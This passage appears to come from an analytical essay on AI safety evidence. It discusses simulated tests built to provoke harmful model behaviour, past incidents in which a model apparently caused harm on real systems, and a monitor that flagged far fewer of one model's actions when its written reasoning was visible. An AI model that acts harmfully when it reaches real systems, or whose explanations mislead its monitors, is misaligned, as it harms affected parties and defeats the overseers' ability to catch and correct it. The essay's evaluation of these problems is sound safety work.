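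Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model states that it is in a simulation. This seems right for a safety claim, since the incidents show that such statements can be wrong. But the 31% and 33% figures don't estimate how often these models would cause harm in use, because Anthropic designed its simulations to provoke harmful behaviour and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in practice.

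The number of past incidents doesn't give that rate either. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four incidents, which involved seven runs. But most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity to cause this kind of harm. To judge how an agent behaves when it unexpectedly reaches a real system, we need to know how many times that happened, just as we need to know how often Waymo's cars encountered school buses.

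Monitoring can provide some protection where tests fall short, but a model's explanations can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the same monitor flagged about 50%.
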